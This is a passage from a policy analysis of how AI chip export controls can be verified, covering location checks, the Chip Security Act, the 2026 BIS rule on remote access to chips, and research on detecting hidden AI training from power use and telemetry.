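Avellar rates the delay check, on-site inspections and return requests as highly effective, and video inspections as medium. On-site inspectors should test the equipment and verify the identity of the people showing them round. In the Super Micro case, one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm. Video inspectors could ask staff to hold up a code chosen on the spot, or use fixed cameras placed in view of one another.

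For a return request, BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to an American embassy or consulate. If a tenth of a buyer's chips were missing, 30 requests would have a 96% chance of including at least one missing chip. Meeting the deadline is weaker evidence of location than a signal delay measured in milliseconds, because a courier could fly a chip from Shenzhen to Singapore in an afternoon. Avellar would require owners to use an established shipping company, which would make such a trip harder to hide. Embassies would also need secure storage and staff who can recognise a fake.

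Inspectors need a complete list to check their count of chips against, and BIS often lacks one. Its export records show how many chips a company has received, but BIS requires only certain approved data centres to keep logs of what is on site. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, bought Nvidia chips for data centres in Malaysia. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Nvidia had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. But Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the sales Nvidia disclosed to the US government were about 50,000 chips short. An inspector working from those disclosures could find every chip listed and still not know that others were missing from the list.

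On-site checks can still start an investigation. NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports that the US government says it opened a criminal inquiry into Megaspeed in 2025 after officials visited the company and interviewed its chief executive. Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

The delay check would be cheap by comparison. Avellar estimates that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. Even $12.5 million is less than the price of 60 of the servers in the Georgia smuggling case.

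### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require some check of this kind for exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. Supporters then tried to attach it to the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century.

The bill would require a "chip security mechanism" but leave the Commerce Department to decide which kinds qualify, so it does not prescribe the delay check. A draft published by the House Rules Committee in July 2025 lists periodic on-site audits or inventories, periodic certifications by American companies that keep control of their chips, and location checks based on signal delay. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text of March 2026, which would require only one mechanism. If Commerce accepted certifications widely,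 the law could add little more than another signed statement.

The March text sets these deadlines, with dates that assume enactment in December 2026:

| Task for the Commerce Department | Deadline | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Require a security mechanism for exported chips | One year after enactment | December 2027 |
| Issue a rule on reporting failures and tampering | One year after enactment | December 2027 |
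| Assess stronger mechanisms | Two years after enactment | December 2028 |
| Require the stronger mechanisms, if it chooses | Two years after the assessment | December 2030 |

Rehman notes that the 2025 version allowed 180 days for the first two tasks and one year for the assessment. The first requirement would apply when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. It appears not to cover chips already installed abroad that stay where they are.

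The reporting duty suits one-sided evidence. BIS would have to receive reports of tampering and of any case in which a mechanism still fails, after a reasonable time for repairs, to confirm that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination. A smuggler therefore could not avoid a report just by keeping a chip offline. But BIS would also receive reports about broken chips and bad connections, and would need enough staff to tell these from smuggling. CBO (2026), the budget office of Congress, expects the bill to create work for the equivalent of ten full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. Commerce could keep a register of where each exported chip is and who uses it, but the bill would not require it to.

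Rehman mainly criticizes the word "periodic", because an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can prepare for them. A company that has sold its chips to China could bring in replicas or borrow someone else's chips. With two audits a year on known dates, it would need a full warehouse for only a few days. Rehman admits to having no legal experience, but the point is sound. The wording does not forbid random dates, so Commerce could fix the problem in its rule without waiting for Congress.

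On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the measure in the defence bill. The Bloomberg reporter Maggie Eastland wrote the next day that the measure needed no further approvals from congressional leaders and that its text had barely changed. Leaders had not yet released the final bill, and both chambers still had to vote on it.

### Can Nvidia do it?

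Chip companies have fought the bill over feasibility, security and sales. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements new, unproven and potentially unworkable. According to former staff members, Nvidia had told congressional staff in 2025 that locating its chips would require entirely new technology and that the result would be easy to fake. Freedom Bunker relays their accounts from the news site Semafor.

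Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia gave a different answer in private. When discussing the technical details, he said, its representatives readily agreed that the company could track its chips, but they never put this in writing. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) repeats his account and adds that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster has an interest in the bill and no document to support his account. Nvidia's own product is better evidence, since the company now requires some customers to run software that reports where their chips are.

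Nvidia could still be right that a determined smuggler would defeat such software. It is much easier to locate the chips of a cloud provider that wants to remain a customer than those of an opponent with a laboratory and a private cable. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, complains that trade associations want proof that the technology works globally before anyone may deploy it globally. The complaint is fair for the delay check, but the bill's other options are older. The Center also mentions on-site audits as an alternative for offline data centres.

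The security objection is that any new function in a chip gives hackers something to attack. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law compares the plan to the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government scheme to build official access into encrypted phones. Almost nobody adopted it. The comparison seems strained, because the Clipper chip was meant to let officials listen to calls, while a signed reply reveals only which chip sent it and when. The bill also would not let anyone switch a chip off remotely. The risk depends on how well manufacturers isolate the signing function from the rest of the chip. Nvidia's tool collects much more than a signature, including how heavily each chip is being used, so a customer might reasonably object to it and still accept a simpler check.

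Foreign buyers may not draw that distinction. China's internet regulator has already questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors, which the company denies having built. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* warns that badly designed rules could erode the trust on which American chip sales depend. IAPS expects location checks to help some sales, because officials who could check a chip's location might have less need to restrict exports to whole countries. Neither side has much evidence, since no government has yet tried such checks. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require each advanced chip to check that it had a valid licence before going online, which would give buyers a stronger reason to worry.

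### A chip in its declared place

Even a perfect location check would not identify who was using a chip. A customer in Shenzhen can rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet, and the chip will still respond to a nearby server within a few milliseconds. Because signals cannot travel faster than light, that response time limits how far the chip can be from the server, but the customer can be anywhere. In ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, from October 2026, co-host Aqib Zakaria estimated that Chinese users could access computing power in Thailand, Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia equal to almost a million H100s, about as much as Zakaria attributed to all the Chinese-designed chips in China. All of those Southeast Asian chips could pass a location check if their owners had declared their locations truthfully.

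## The 2026 US rule on renting AI chips remotely

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not lawfully buy Nvidia's best chips could usually rent them in Malaysia. The chips stayed there, and the customer received only the results of the calculations. BIS concluded in 2009 that selling computing power over a network is not an export, and repeated this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

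In October 2023 BIS restricted exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. BIS did not specify whether a chip in Malaysia was "for" a Chinese company that only rented it. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the largest importers of these chips (National Law Review, 2026). Earlier in 2026 BIS said it would enforce the licence requirement for Chinese companies' operations abroad. But NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* noted that this guidance let data centres keep using the chips they already had.

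BIS closed most of the gap with an interim final rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", which took effect on 19 November 2026. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced AI chip, or a server containing one, now needs a licence if they know it is going to a data centre outside the United States that provides or will provide more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to or for restricted companies. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved. Restricted companies are those that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or in one of about two dozen countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

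To apply the rule, an exporter has to find out who uses a data centre and how much of it they use. One exemption also depends on what they use it for.

### Where the line falls

National Law Review puts the TPP of an H100 or H200 at 15,832. Multiplying by the number of chips gives

757 × 15,832 = 11,984,824

758 × 15,832 = 12,000,656

so 757 chips fall just below the line and the 758th crosses it. Newer hardware reaches the line with fewer units:

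| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Most units below the line |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 757 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 573 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 333 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 222 |
| Cabinet of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 4 |
| Cabinet of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 3 |

A customer could reach the threshold with 95 eight-chip servers, which would cost about $22 million at the price in the Georgia smuggling case and draw about one megawatt, excluding cooling. In May 2025, BIS advised exporters to look closely at data centres above ten megawatts. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a guide to the rule by the law firm WilmerHale, calls the threshold notably low.

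It is a threshold for capacity, so it does not limit the total amount of work. An H100's TPP of 15,832 corresponds to 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second. In training, chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and 40% of peak speed is a reasonable assumption. At that rate, 757 of them perform

757 × 989.5 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10¹⁷ operations a second

and reach 10²⁴ operations in about 3.3 million seconds, or 39 days. That is roughly three times the computation that OpenAI used to train GPT-3, its leading language model of 2020. A customer who rented 7,570 chips instead could do the same work in four days, but the data centre would then be far over the line.

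The line rules out the largest projects at a single site, since a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take 757 H100s more than ten years. But the line doesn't distinguish between smaller runs by their purpose.

### Several customers, several sites

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds that the rule leaves unclear whether operators must add up the access of separate restricted customers. Suppose a data centre in Thailand rents 20 H100s to each of 38 Chinese online shops. Each shop is far below the threshold, but together they rent 760 chips. If the operator must add them up, it needs a licence to keep serving these small shops. Otherwise, several companies working together could each rent 757 chips, and the operator would have to discover that they were cooperating.

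Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises operators to track computing power by "customer group", which would at least combine subsidiaries of the same parent. Even this tracking requires new records, because cloud providers move customers between chips as demand changes. Operators need to know how much capacity a customer can use at once, which a monthly bill for chip-hours does not show. A bill for 72,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month could mean 100 chips running continuously or 1,000 chips running for three days.

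Operators must also count "linked data centres" together, meaning sites whose network connections let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single whole. This stops an operator from splitting one large cluster into ten small ones on paper, but it is less effective if a customer does the splitting. A Chinese company could rent 757 chips from each of ten unrelated operators and stay just below the threshold with each one. If the company connected the sites to train one model, they would arguably count as linked, but the operators might not know about each other. Inference is easier to divide, since ten copies of a finished model can answer users without communicating with one another.

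### Headquarters, parents and customers' customers

Data centres applying the headquarters test use corporate records to establish a customer's nationality. If a Shenzhen company rents chips through a Singapore subsidiary, the test still covers the subsidiary because of where its parent is based. BIS says it wants to stop avoidance "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs", so it expects data centres to check whether people or companies in the restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control the customer. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) interprets this as extending the idea of an ultimate parent to include control as well as ownership.

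This is the part of the rule that outsiders can test best, because company registers, stock-exchange filings and sanctions databases exist independently of the customer. A search of all three can still miss an owner who holds shares through nominees. A minority investor with a veto over the company's decisions would also be hard to classify.

The rule also covers the customer's customers. BIS's explanation of the rule includes cases where a data centre serves an unrestricted company that trains models for a restricted one, takes part in training them, or merely provides models to it. (The rule calls AI "super intelligence" and these models "SI models".) An operator may know that a Thai start-up rents 1,000 of its chips but not who pays the start-up for access to its chatbot. Suppose that one of the start-up's hundred clients is Chinese and accounts for 1% of its traffic. The words "to or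 for" could mean that this client benefits from ten chips or from all 1,000.

To find out, operators would have to ask customers for information about their own clients. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing contracts may not give operators the right to that information. Katten recommends new contracts that ban resale to restricted companies and let the operator audit, suspend or terminate a customer. The audit right is the most useful of these, because the others depend on someone discovering a violation.

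### When a data centre will not answer

Under ordinary export rules, a seller may avoid learning awkward facts by asking fewer questions. BIS has tried to remove that advantage by requiring exporters to obtain information about the data centre's know-your-customer checks and be able to give it to BIS. If the data centre refuses or cannot provide enough information, this is a "red flag", and BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use. The exporter must then resolve the doubt before shipping or apply for a licence.

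The rule gives every exporter of covered chips a legal reason to be as careful as the chip maker that tried to verify the Thai buyer in the Georgia case. It also puts the burden of proof on the party with the best information, much as the Security Council did with Iraq. But a data centre's failure to answer is only weak evidence that it has Chinese customers, because an honest one may be bound by confidentiality agreements or keep poor records.

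False answers are a harder problem because each party mostly passes on a declaration by the one before. A customer tells the data centre who owns it, the data centre tells the exporter what checks it made, and the exporter keeps the file in case BIS asks. A data centre with tidy but invented customer files can satisfy the exporter more easily than one that admits it does not know who controls its largest tenant. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the conspirators supplied false leases for much the same purpose.

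If an exporter has sold a data centre 10,000 chips and the list of customers explains the use of only 3,000, it can ask about the other 7,000 and compare the answer with electricity bills. An operator determined to lie can invent customers for those chips too, but each one needs an address, owners and a plausible reason to rent them. Malaysia may soon provide an independent check on both the chip count and the electricity bills. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

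### Chips that only make recommendations

The licence requirement does not apply to computing power provided only for "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that picks the next video on a social media app. Such a system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. It may base its choices on users' behaviour, their past purchases or the attributes of the items. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) points out that the exemption may help social media and shopping companies that would otherwise need a licence.

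To use the exemption, the supplier submits an online report to BIS. According to Katten, the report includes the customer, the aggregate TPP provided and the checks the supplier carried out. Officials could compare the customer's name with company records and the TPP with sales invoices. But the most important claim, that the chips are used only for recommendations, rests on the supplier's own checks. Katten, Holland & Knight and WilmerHale all discuss the exemption, but none describes an inspection, usage log or technical test attached to it.

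Under its general powers, BIS could still send an officer to the site or prosecute someone for a false report, but counting the chips would not reveal their workload. Operators who rent out whole servers often cannot see what software their customers run. Power use and telemetry might provide clues, but the accounts of the exemption mention no duty to collect them.

"Exclusively" is also hard to verify, because it covers every hour of operation. Suppose a video company truthfully reports that it rents 10,000 H100s for recommendations, but for six hours each night, when traffic falls, it uses them to train a language model. At 40% of peak speed, the training would reach 10²⁴ operations in 12 nights. The report would still be accurate about the customer, the TPP and the daytime use.

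The definition could help an inspector in one respect, because it excludes any system that generates text, images, audio, video, software or other new content. According to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*, it also excludes systems that incorporate a model capable of doing so. An official who found a working language model on the servers would therefore not need to establish what the company meant to do with it.

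The same strictness may cause trouble for honest companies. If a shop used a language model to summarise product descriptions before ranking them, its recommender would include a model that can generate text. The company's engineers could add such a model in a routine software update without telling the data centre, and a previously accurate report would become false.

The exemption may not last. Katten notes that BIS writes in its explanation of the rule that operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days but then need a licence, which appears to contradict the exemption. Katten advises companies to confirm that the exemption is available before relying on it.

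### Five countries and a monthly report

BIS also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are, because it considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. No licence is needed if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, but the supplier must then report its shipments to BIS every month.

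National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists what goes into the reports: the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product, its total processing performance (TPP), the quantity and the date. Suppliers must file by the first business day of the following month, so reports on the first shipments under the rule were due on 1 December 2026.

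These reports should give BIS a better inventory of exempt American companies' chips. An official could add up the reported quantities and then count the chips in an American company's Malaysian data centre. But the published list of the reports' contents does not include serial numbers, so the count could match even if someone had swapped the chips. Suppliers also don't have to report how recipients use the chips. The exemption applies only to the five-country requirement. An American company that rents more than 12 million TPP in Malaysia to a Chinese customer still needs a licence, because the remote-access control has no exception for American operators.

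Before adopting this narrower approach, the US government had planned to require licences for chips almost everywhere. The Biden administration published BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025. The rule also covered the parameters of the most advanced closed AI models. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), companies in 18 allied countries and territories could have received chips without a licence, while many other countries would have faced caps. An exception for small orders would have let suppliers send any one recipient up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s.

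Larger operators could have applied to become "validated end users". BIS would have vetted a company once and then let it build data centres without a licence for each shipment. A "universal" authorisation, for companies from the United States and certain allied countries, would have covered sites in most of the world, but the company would have had to keep at least 75% of its controlled chips in the United States and those allies. A "national" authorisation, for companies based in any other country not under an arms embargo, would have covered specified locations up to a set scale. BIS could have checked these conditions largely by counting chips.

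SIA (2025), the American chip industry's trade association, objected that the Diffusion Rule would apply to mainstream products regardless of their use or the size of the cluster. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* reports that BIS cited the burden on industry and the resentment of countries with "second-tier" status. The November 2026 rule formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, along with the validated end-user scheme for data centres. The replacement leaves alone most sales to ordinary customers in allied countries but requires exporters to know much more about who rents the chips.

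### Chips already in place

BIS regulates installed chips by treating a change of use as a new transaction, since it cannot refuse an export that took place in 2024. If a data centre starts providing restricted companies with more than 12 million TPP, BIS considers this an in-country transfer, even though the chips have not moved. The owner or operator needs a licence, even if the operator had no part in importing the chips. Exporters that ship without a licence must warn their customers of this requirement.

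Data centres that were already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect on 19 November 2026, to continue. Applying by then is not enough. At BIS's 2025 average of 62 days per application, an operator would have to apply by 17 December 2026, four weeks after the rule took effect, and these applications involve questions that BIS has not dealt with before.

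The rule does not define "significant volume". A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) calls it reasonable to expect the phrase to cover anything above 12 million TPP, and WilmerHale reads BIS's intention similarly. If BIS meant a lower figure, some operators would need a licence for existing customers but not for new customers of the same size. BIS will consider applications case by case but has not explained what would lead it to approve or refuse one. An operator who misses the deadline may face "future export restrictions". Legal 500 lists what happens to operators who apply in time but get no answer as an open question. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, but the rule applies in the meantime.

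### Did BIS already ban this?

BIS also reinterpreted the old control. It now maintains that, since 2023, a chip has counted as "for" a restricted company if that company bought it, directly or indirectly, or remotely used more than half of the data centre's computing power. It wants companies that broke the control under this reading to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past deployments contestable. The claims are hard to reconcile with BIS's earlier advice that selling computing power was not an export, and operators who followed that advice have reason to feel misled.

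The two controls measure different things, so a data centre can pass one and fail the other. This table applies them to some invented data centres full of H100s:

| Chips on site | Chips rented to one Chinese company | More than half? | More than 12 million TPP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 600 | Yes | No (9.5 million) |
| 2,000 | 700 | No | No (11.1 million) |
| 10,000 | 4,900 | No | Yes (77.6 million) |
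| 10,000 | 6,000 | Yes | Yes (95.0 million) |

Nvidia has begun requiring partners to provide 51% of their services to non-Chinese clients, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*. The data centre with 4,900 chips rented out would meet that condition but still be more than six times over the new threshold.

Lawyers also question whether BIS has the power to regulate rentals at all. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority from Congress. The House passed the bill, but it has been stalled in the Senate for more than ten months. In the rule, BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". That argument seems stronger for new sales, to which BIS has long been able to attach end-use conditions, than for a foreign operator that bought its chips years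 ago and has only changed its customers.

BIS (2026) announced that the rule would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions, and that it was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this wording as a sign that agencies disagreed about issuing the rule. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS will still have to process the applications and investigate false declarations.

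The rule covers exports and transfers abroad, so National Law Review concludes that it does not apply to chips in American data centres. For critics who want tighter controls, this is the most obvious omission, because a Chinese company could rent 5,000 H100s in Virginia without triggering the rule. American investigators could obtain the operator's records far more easily there than in Malaysia, but the rule does not require the operator to report the customer.

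The research firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Delayed contracts may still go ahead with a licence, so this figure does not measure lost sales. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese laboratories may train their models at home and run them overseas. They could spread the overseas work over many unrelated data centres and stay below 12 million TPP at each one.

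## Telling AI training from other work by power use and telemetry

If Chinese laboratories train their models at home and run them overseas, as SemiAnalysis expects, the overseas chips should do only inference. At present, an inspector would have to take the operator's word for that. But training and inference draw power in different patterns, and in 2026 several researchers tested whether an outsider could tell them apart without seeing the customer's code or data.

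In April 2026, Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated workload classification (sorting computing jobs by type) as ready to use where operators cooperate, but as still needing engineering work where they try to hide what they are doing. Ansari found no published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use.

### What a training step looks like from outside

A training step begins with the forward pass, in which the chip runs examples through the model. In the backward pass, the chip works back through the model's layers to calculate how a small change in each parameter would change the error. It then updates the parameters. Inference needs only the forward pass.

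The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training a model on a page of text takes about three times as much as having the model read it. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) argue in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that an operator cannot avoid the extra energy use without giving up updating the model. But an inspector can't identify training by high energy use alone, because a chip that serves three times as many users also does three times as much work.

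The timing of the power draw is more informative. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that the parameter update was the most recognisable stage of training. During the update, the chip mostly moves data to and from memory, so its arithmetic units do less work and its power draw briefly dips.

In a large training run, thousands of chips go through these stages together, then exchange results and start again. Power falls by about 30% during the exchange, and the cycle repeats about once a second, according to the published measurements used for the simulations in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026). Inference lacks this steady rhythm because chatbot users send requests at irregular times.

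Some inference still resembles training. A language model first reads the whole prompt at once, which keeps the arithmetic units busy, much as a training forward pass does. It then generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, spending much of that time fetching parameters from memory. Rahman and Tajdari compared 286 non-training set-ups with real training on a single static measure, the amount of arithmetic a chip does for each byte it fetches. For 101 of them (35%), the figure fell within the range for training. An inspector therefore needs to see how the work changes over time.

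### Classifiers that have seen training

Rahman and Tajdari used nine of the readings that Nvidia chips already report about themselves, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. They recorded these once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200, for a total of about 117 GPU-hours. Of the runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were either other work, such as video rendering and cryptocurrency mining, or idle chips. In 421 of the training runs, they disguised the training as something else.

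The classifier is a random forest, a collection of 400 decision trees that each vote on whether a 30-second window of readings shows training. It classified 98.2% of windows correctly. It identified 98.9% of the training windows and mislabeled 3.06% of the other windows as training.

When the researchers trained the classifier on undisguised work from eight GPU types and tested it on the ninth, it was right at least 99% of the time. It caught every disguise it had been trained on, but its accuracy on other disguises averaged 92.2%. Accuracy was below 90% for five of the 20 families of disguise, and 42.6% for the hardest. Inspectors have to expect disguises that nobody has catalogued, so these figures matter more for treaty verification than the 98.2%. Detection was better when training ran on several GPUs at once, at 99.6% or more, but no test involved more than eight GPUs or more than one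 machine.

The readings also have to be accurate and unaltered. Rahman and Tajdari used a smart plug to compare the power reported by the chip in one desktop computer with the power the computer drew at the wall. During ordinary work, each extra watt that the chip reported corresponded to an extra 0.97 watts at the plug. But an operator normally controls the software that passes on the readings, and could replace them with false ones. Unprotected telemetry is therefore another declaration by the operator, repeated every second. Rahman and Tajdari want chips to protect the readings from tampering, sign them, and prove that the monitoring software is genuine, but no chip yet does all three.

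Gargiulo and Kulp avoided the problem by measuring from outside, with a current probe clamped around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They took 930 five-second recordings at ten million samples a second, covering 17 open-weight language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their random forest sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. Most of the useful signal was in slow changes, and accuracy was still about 95% with 256 times fewer samples, so a much cheaper instrument might be enough.

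They also recorded 680 runs of training disguised in four ways. They tested the detector on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, and 48–88% under the other, depending on the model. Adding a rule that detects the dip in power during a parameter update raised this to 98–100%. They chose the rule's threshold so that it caused no new false alarms on their own recordings.

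All of this came from a single chip, and the inference recordings covered only prompt reading, not text generation. Kimpson, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, later rebuilt two versions of the classifier from the published recordings and tried them on another set. This was not an exact replication, because Kimpson used different models and a slower sampling rate, and the rebuilt classifier was less accurate than the original even on the original data. The version trained on disguises labelled all the declared prompt reading as training. The version trained without them mislabelled only 2.4% of it but entirely missed one of the hidden training runs.

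### Looking for anything undeclared

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried the opposite approach, using a detector that learns only what the declared work looks like and flags everything else. It therefore needs no examples of prohibited training or of disguises. Kimpson calls this a signature check.

The experiment used one H200, a current probe and 23.4 hours of recordings. The declared work consisted of reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. Kimpson fitted an isolation forest to recordings of this work, which repeatedly splits the recordings at random values and counts how many splits it takes to separate one five-second window from the rest. An unusual window needs only a few splits, so it gets a high score. Kimpson set the threshold so that 5% of the windows in separate recordings of declared work scored above it. The monitor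 raises an alarm only when three out of five consecutive windows are above the threshold, so that a single odd window doesn't trigger it.

On the test day, Kimpson hid 192 episodes of training inside declared inference, each lasting between 5 seconds and 4 minutes. The recordings cut four of them short, and the monitor detected the other 188, typically three seconds after training began. Kimpson's count of detections includes 47 episodes that started when an alarm was already on. In separate tests of five kinds of disguise, the detector flagged at least 99.9% of the training windows.

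The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but this is limited reassurance because the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. It generated text for only 28.5 minutes and read no prompts that day. The margin between permitted and hidden work was also thin. The hidden run most similar to declared work had a lowest score of 0.658, compared with a threshold of 0.629.

The two approaches answer different questions, so they react differently to the same event:

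| What happens | Classifier of training | Signature check |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared training of a familiar kind | Alarm | Alarm |
| Training in a form nobody anticipated | May pass as inference | Alarm, if it looks different enough from declared work |
| Undeclared work that has nothing to do with AI | No alarm | Alarm |
| Declared work missing from the examples | May raise an alarm | Usually raises an alarm |

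When the chip did undeclared non-AI work, Kimpson's signature check was in alarm 99.8% of the time, while the classifier run beside it raised no alarms. The signature check's alarm is false if operators have only promised not to train, but correct if they have promised to declare every job, as it would be for nuclear material removed "for purposes unknown". Kimpson favours requiring operators to declare every job, and would treat an alarm as the IAEA treats an anomaly, which starts an inquiry and may have an innocent explanation.

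### A complete and honest reference

The signature check depends on a reference set of recordings that defines declared work. This set must include every kind of work the operator has declared and nothing else. It comes from the operator's own chips, so the inspectors need to control how the recordings are made.

An incomplete reference usually makes the monitor raise alarms on permitted work. When Kimpson built a reference from text generation alone, the monitor was in alarm 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. Such a monitor is useless, but inspectors would notice the problem within minutes and could fix it by recording the missing work.

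A silent failure is more dangerous. With one faulty reference, the monitor missed all 188 hidden episodes and raised no alarms on declared work. To inspectors, it would have looked the same as a working monitor at a compliant site. Corrupted references also produced silent failures. Iraq's account of its growth medium was suspicious because it balanced to within a kilogram, but inspectors get no such clue from a monitor that raises no alarms.

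Kimpson recommends testing the monitor with work that the inspectors know to be training. In one test, the good monitor flagged all of the training windows and the faulty one flagged 0.17%, so a single test would have exposed the fault. But the test does not catch every fault, because a monitor with one corrupted reference still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training windows and missed a hidden run completely. The test job therefore has to resemble the hidden training that the inspectors are worried about, which brings back some of the guesswork that the signature check was supposed to remove.

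Recording the reference would also take time. References that Kimpson made from about four minutes of text generation flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days, so inspectors would have to return for several sessions. Kimpson's operator declared only three kinds of work, all using one small model with 168 million parameters. A commercial data centre may run hundreds of models, each with its own pattern of use, and customers change them all the time. Kimpson did not test how much more recording a longer declaration would need.

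### False alarms from 10,000 chips

One false alarm in 8.8 GPU-hours would be tolerable in a laboratory. Applied naively to a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, the rate gives

10,000 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 1,100 false alarms an hour.

If each alarm took ten minutes to resolve, the data centre would need about 190 people on duty at all times. In less than three hours, the number of alarms would exceed the number of field activities the IAEA carried out in all of 2024 (about 3,000).

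The true rate could be very different, since the estimate rests on a single alarm. Kimpson's 95% upper limits are 0.6 alarms an hour for an idle chip and 6.3 for one generating text, or 6,000 and 63,000 an hour across 10,000 chips. At Rahman and Tajdari's false-positive rate of 3.06%, the classifier would wrongly flag three or four of the 120 half-minute windows in an hour on a chip that never trains, or about 37,000 an hour across 10,000 chips. That figure counts single windows, without Kimpson's requirement of three out of five, so it overstates the number of alarms that would reach an inspector.

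Inspectors could look for many simultaneous alarms instead of investigating each chip. If false alarms are independent and last a minute each, 1,100 an hour would leave an average of fewer than 20 of the 10,000 chips in alarm at any moment. Inspectors could then ignore anything below, say, 100 simultaneous alarms and still easily spot a hidden training run on 500 chips. However, false alarms may not be independent. A software update could change the signature of every chip in the building and set off thousands of alarms at once.

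Another option is to measure the whole building's power use. The power use of chips in a large training run rises and falls together, so their combined swing grows in proportion to the number of chips. Independent fluctuations partly cancel out, so their sum grows only with the square root of that number. With 10,000 chips instead of one, the swing from synchronised training would be 10,000 times as large, while the independent noise would be only 100 times as large.

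In the datacentre study, Kimpson and colleagues tested this idea with simulated power readings. Their program divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames and measures how strongly the power oscillates at each frequency in each frame. It then looks for a strong oscillation that persists across frames, even if its frequency drifts gradually, as it does in a real training run. Submarine hunters developed this technique to follow the sound of a moving vessel. With one meter taking at least two readings a second, the program detected at least 96% of training by operators who were not hiding it, and gave false alarms in 1% of the five-minute periods without training.

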